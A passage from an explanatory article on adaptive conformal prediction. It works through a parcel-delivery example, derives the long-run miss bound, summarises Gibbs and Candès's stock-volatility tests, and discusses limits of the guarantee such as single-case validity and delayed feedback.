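| 2 | 0.055 | ±45 minutes | 30 minutes | Hit |
| 3 | 0.060 | ±45 minutes | 70 minutes | Miss |
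| 4 | 0.015 | ±80 minutes | 95 minutes | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Any time | 60 minutes | Hit |

Once the setting is below zero, the method outputs "any time", which can't be wrong. The setting then rises by 0.005 per parcel, so customers get this useless output for parcels 5 to 10.

The guarantee follows from this behaviour. The setting can't fall below −γ, because below zero every case is a hit. Each miss beyond the permitted 10% uses up some of the distance between the starting value and −γ. With a start of 0.1, the method can therefore never have made more than

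(0.1 + γ)/γ

misses above 10% of the cases so far. For γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, this is 21. After 1,000 parcels there can be at most 121 misses, and after 100,000 at most 10,021. A similar argument limits how far the misses can fall short of 10%, so the long-run rate approaches exactly 10%. Like the regret bound for weighted forecasters, this holds for any sequence of outcomes.

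A larger step gives a tighter limit but makes the intervals vary more in width. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage, and measured coverage over periods of about two years. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. It failed on Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. On all four, the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, and the method also did well on the other eight.

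### What the stated frequency is worth

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over the stream of cases. A forecaster could meet it by answering "any time" for nine parcels out of ten and giving an impossible time for the tenth. The adaptive method usually does much better, but only because the model's predictions and the recent scores are informative, and the theorem doesn't require them to be.

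Ordinary conformal prediction also does not provide assurance about one particular case. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, class it with methods whose validity applies to the procedure and not to any single result. A doctor may know that 90% of a system's intervals contain the true value and also see that her patient has a rare condition. The 90% is then a poor estimate of the chance that this patient's interval is right, and the procedure does not provide a better one.

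The adaptive method also depends on learning outcomes promptly. A courier firm learns every arrival time within a day or so, and a customer who waited in vain is annoyed but unharmed. If the setting starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the first 23 intervals could all be wrong before the method widens the interval to "any time", and the firm could probably tolerate that. In a hospital, the correct diagnosis may take weeks to emerge. If 200 more patients arrive before the first outcome is known, the setting stays the same for all of them, and the guarantee doesn't rule out all 200 intervals being wrong.
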